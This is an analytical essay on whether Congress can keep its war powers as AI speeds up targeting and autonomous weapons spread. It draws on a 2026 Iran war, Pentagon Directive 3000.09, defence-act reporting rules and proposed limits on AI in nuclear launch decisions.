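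The nuclear launch system is justified by the need to answer an attack within minutes, but that need doesn't explain why a president should be able to launch a first strike alone. When he answers an attack, the enemy has set the timetable and his power to repel attacks covers the response, whereas before a first strike he usually sets the timetable himself and could go to Congress. The hard case is an enemy attack that appears imminent but has not begun. The launch procedure is the same in all these situations, so it also lets a president start a nuclear war at a time of his choosing. Members of Congress have proposed bills to change that.

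Autonomous weapons could create the same problem. If Congress accepts a system that can strike back within seconds because the country may need it in an emergency, a later president may be able to use it when there is no emergency.

### The Iran war

In the 2026 Iran war, AI sped up the bombing, but people decided when to begin. The US military build-up in the Middle East started in late January, 33 days before the first strikes. By 26 February, it included two aircraft carrier groups and was the largest force of American warships and aircraft there in decades, according to Military Times' *US military assembles largest force of warships, aircraft in Middle East* (2026).

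Congress knew that war was possible. Senators Tim Kaine and Rand Paul introduced a war powers resolution on 29 January. Three weeks later, Trump was openly considering strikes, but Axios' *Congress risks major loss to Trump over war powers vote on Iran* (2026) reported little movement towards a Senate vote before any strikes. On 26 February, House Democratic leaders promised to force a vote the following week. The Intercept (2026) warned that day that Trump or Israel could attack before the vote, and both attacked on 28 February.

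Congress had a month to respond, and in 1941 it had declared war within a day, but this time it lacked a majority ready to act, let alone enough votes to override a veto. The Intercept reported that observers expected the House resolution to fail whenever it came to a vote, partly because some Democrats opposed it.

A vote in Congress would not necessarily have deprived Trump of the advantage of surprise, which may have helped the opening strikes kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Congress can authorise a war without knowing the date. It authorised the Iraq war in October 2002, about five months before the invasion, after George W. Bush had asked it to. *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran* (Mascaro, 2026) contrasts Bush's effort to win the 2002 vote with Trump's decision to act alone.

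AI made a much bigger difference once the war had started. The US-Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting and command platform that runs on Palantir's software. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. Planners may have checked many of the first day's targets during the build-up, so the rate of strikes does not show how long anyone spent checking each one.

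Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, and that mistakes will follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a hearing in Washington in September. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

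Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the head of US Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Leaders who expect AI to deliver a quick victory may be more willing to start a war without asking Congress, but there is no direct evidence that this expectation influenced Trump's decision in February.

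AI weakens the 60-day clock because it finds targets faster, which lets a president do far more damage before the deadline. Congress could shorten the clock, but even a 48-hour limit would not have prevented the first 1,000 strikes.

The attack also meant that members of Congress who had been preparing in February to vote on whether to prevent a war were voting the following week on whether to stop one, with Iran's leader dead and American troops in danger. OPB's *Congress gears up for vote on Trump's war powers in Iran* (2026) reported that it was unclear how even a successful resolution would immediately change the situation. Iran could keep fighting after the United States stopped, and a president can portray withdrawal as abandoning troops under fire. The House voted 214 to 208 in July to end the war, days after four US troops had been killed in the region, according to Roll Call's *Resolution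 calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026).

If a machine started a war in seconds, Congress would be in much the same position as on 1 March, having lost its chance to decide beforehand but kept its powers to stop the war. Those powers are hard to use because the president has a veto and it is difficult to get out of a war once both sides are fighting, but neither obstacle depends on how quickly the war began.

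## Can Congress oversee military AI, and what has it tried to require?

Congress cannot limit a military system it does not know about. The claim that AI makes the use of force too opaque to oversee comes mainly from Deeks, who calls the problem a "double black box". Agencies classify most national security decisions, so they are already hard for outsiders to examine. AI adds a second layer of opacity, because even the people who build and use a system often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

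Deeks's Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, which summarises her 2025 book of the same name, argues that AI makes existing secrecy problems worse. A committee that gets past the secrecy can normally ask an official for his reasons, but an official who followed a model's recommendation may not know the reasons behind it. Secrecy also keeps out most of the independent researchers who might find the model's faults.

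Congress might not learn how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed, or what part it played in civilian deaths. It also might not know that analysts had used AI to produce an important intelligence report, even though it relies on such reports when it votes on a war. Legislators may not even know which incidents to investigate, according to Patel's (2025) book review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*.

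So far, ordinary secrecy seems to be the bigger obstacle. Senators wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 to ask about the Minab school strike, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to O'Connor. The Pentagon could probably settle much of the argument about AI's part in the strike by releasing records of what the software recommended and who checked it, without having to explain the model's inner workings.

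Congress has struggled to see even policies that don't involve AI. In 2018 Trump signed NSPM-13, a classified memorandum that let the defence secretary approve more offensive cyber operations without asking the president. Members of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee asked to see it, and the White House refused for months before letting some of them read it. In the defence act for 2020, Congress required written notice within 15 days whenever a president delegates such powers. A president who delegated the power to start a war would probably use a similar document.

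### Deeks's framework statute

Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI in a single statute. It would restrict how agencies use such systems and ban AI from nuclear command and control. Officials would have to report on their use of AI and notify Congress of certain decisions, much as the War Powers Resolution requires for hostilities. She also proposes a joint committee of both chambers with permanent staff, since few members know much about the technology. If Congress cannot agree on the whole package, she would settle for the reporting requirements.

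One of her main models is the law on covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad without revealing the US role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally reports it to the intelligence committees before it starts. A similar rule for AI would make the president personally responsible for a high-risk system and create a document that Congress could ask about. But it would not give Congress a vote, just as the committees can object to a covert action or try to cut off its money but the president does not need their consent.

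Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, supports more reporting but doubts that these models suit military AI, because they are built around separate, identifiable actions, such as a strike or a covert operation. An AI system that helps to run a battlefield may work continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs or mistakes must be reported. She also asks whether members would need to see training data or simulations, and whether they and their staff have the expertise to judge them.

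This objection is strong for targeting systems like Maven. Congress would have learned very little from thousands of notices about individual targets in Iran. The objection is much weaker for the decisions that matter most to war powers: approving a weapon, waiving a safety rule or authorising a machine to strike back. Officials make each of these decisions at a particular time, so Congress could require notice of the decision instead of every later use.

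Deeks also doubts that Congress wants to oversee military AI, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China. But Congress's record on autonomous weapons is better than that suggests, at least in demanding information.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can study the area, activate a weapon and let it choose its targets. The Pentagon's statement that a human operator "has always been in the loop", quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, therefore suggests more human control than the directive requires.

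A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised defences that intercept fast attacks on bases, vehicles and ships.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how Congress has gradually added reporting rules. The 2024 defence act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act added an unclassified notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons for the waiver and its expected length.

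These laws largely avoid Patel's problem, because approvals, waivers and rule changes are discrete events. But the notices come after the decision, and they cover autonomous weapons rather than the AI-enabled targeting used against Iran. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

The 2026 act separately requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A highly classified system with 30 operators could be among the most dangerous and still be exempt.

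Congress can also have its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), investigate the Pentagon. In October 2026 the GAO found that the Pentagon's AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons that recognise targets. Congress can therefore learn a good deal about military AI when it asks, even if it cannot force the Pentagon to follow its own rules.

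Those rules are also easy for a president to change. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering a broad revision of Biden-era limits on military AI (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rushed revision might shorten testing or weaken human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. The Pentagon has 30 days after changing the directive to brief Congress, so the new rules could be in force before Congress is briefed.

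The Pentagon is also prepared to reorganise its forces around autonomous weapons without new legislation. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Congress must authorise by statute. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a Pentagon memo of 30 November (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

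### The 2027 defence bill

Both chambers have proposed stronger rules in their versions of the 2027 defence bill. The Senate committee's text draws mainly on Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would write the directive's review process into law and explain what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind the choice of targets and keep a register of failures and near misses.

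Those records could do more to address the double black box than another general promise of human judgment, if Congress can get them. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office that would check whether the weapons work as expected faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

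The House committee's text gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and more freedom over the details. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. It would also extend the limits on autonomous weapons to AI that helps plan missions and select targets, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. This matters because people still ordered the strikes on Iran, so a law limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues for treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

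Congress had not passed a final defence bill by early December. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the Iran war and parts of the bill. The motion to take it up won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Tim Kaine said Democrats would not take up a defence bill without a significant discussion of a war that both chambers had called illegal, as quoted in NOTUS's *Senate Democrats Filibuster Defense Bill to Protest Iran War and Budget Hike*.

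The House passed its version by 216 to 212 eight days later, with most Democrats opposed. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued that supporting any defence measure meant "de facto supporting this war". He had some reason to worry, since Clinton's lawyers had treated funding as authorisation for the war in Kosovo. House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter ID measure that had already stalled in the Senate. The rules on military AI have therefore been held up partly by a dispute about war powers that has little to do with AI.

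### The military case against limits

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports statutory limits, sets out the case for autonomy. AI can sort through more sensor data than any human staff, and commanders who understand a situation sooner can act before the enemy. The best argument is that a weapon that must wait for approval becomes useless if an enemy jams its link to the operator.

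Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy went further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Another objection, a practical one, is that Congress may be slow to update detailed rules in a statute when the technology changes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting such rules expire after a year or two, so that Congress must revisit them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that autonomy is useful when jamming cuts a weapon off from its operator, but also dangerous because nobody can then call the weapon back. It proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could get waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

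Five seconds might stop an operator from approving targets by reflex, but it is not long enough to check whether a building is a school. Witnesses at the September hearing in Washington told Congress more broadly that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio reports.

The exemption answers the most serious military objection, since ships and bases have relied on automatic defences such as Phalanx and Patriot for decades. It would do little harm to Congress's role if it covered only interception. But a loosely written exemption for "defensive" systems might also cover strikes on the launcher, and so allow the decision to start a war to be delegated, which is what Deeks worries about. The directive's own exemption is safer in this respect because it covers intercepting attacks, not retaliation.

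### Nuclear weapons

Congress has gone furthest on nuclear weapons, but so far it has enacted only a statement of policy. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty and cuts off no funding, and it treats the decision to use nuclear weapons as the president's.

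The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, which Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and two colleagues introduced in 2023, was stricter. It would have barred the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, with an autonomous weapon that lacks meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The Senate committee's 2027 text revives part of the idea by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, as a separate bill that Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in June would.

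The omission matters because nuclear planners could use AI to prepare the options a president sees and still comply with the Senate text, as long as the president made the final choice.

Since 2016, Markey and Lieu have also repeatedly introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which would bar a president from launching a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The president could still respond alone after determining that an enemy had launched nuclear weapons at the United States or an ally. Opponents argue that the threat of first use deters large conventional, chemical and biological attacks, and that requiring a vote would make that threat less credible.

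The bill would make an unauthorised first strike clearly illegal, which would give officers much firmer grounds for refusing the order, though the president would still be physically able to send it. Its weak point is that it relies on the president to determine whether an enemy has launched. If a false alarm from a faulty AI warning system convinced him that one had, he could order a nuclear strike without asking Congress and believe he was complying with the law.

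### Human control and congressional control

The measures differ in whether they keep a person in the decision, and in whether they keep Congress in it:

| Measure | Status | Human in the decision? | Congress in the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks's framework statute | Proposed | Yes for nuclear weapons; limits on other high-risk uses | Informed, but no vote |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, update overdue | Yes, but perhaps only when activating the weapon | No |
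| Reporting rules in the 2024–26 defence acts | In force | Not required | Informed afterwards |
| Senate text for 2027 | Pending | Yes | No |
| House text for 2027 | Pending | Yes, an identifiable commander or operator | No |
| Section 1638 | In force, as policy only | Yes, for nuclear weapons | No |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | Not passed | Yes, for nuclear weapons | No |
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act | Not passed | Not addressed | Yes, before a first strike |

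The rules on human control do little to protect Congress's war powers because the human is always someone in the president's chain of command. The rules are worth having because they make sure that the armed forces act on the orders of the president and his officers. But a president who wants to start a war without a vote can comply with them all. The Senate text, for example, would not have required Trump to ask Congress before he attacked Iran.

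Human control does protect Congress against one danger, that a machine will start a war by launching a nuclear weapon or retaliating on its own before anyone has considered a vote. It also gives Congress an identifiable person to question afterwards, which is useful when officials might otherwise blame the software.

Congress could protect its role more directly by requiring its authorisation before anyone activates a system that can attack another country's territory without further orders. The 2019 cyber law is a rough model, since Congress named the countries and set the conditions in advance. A president would probably object that such a law interferes with his power to repel attacks. For uses beyond repelling attacks, Congress could rely on its control of military spending and its constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces.
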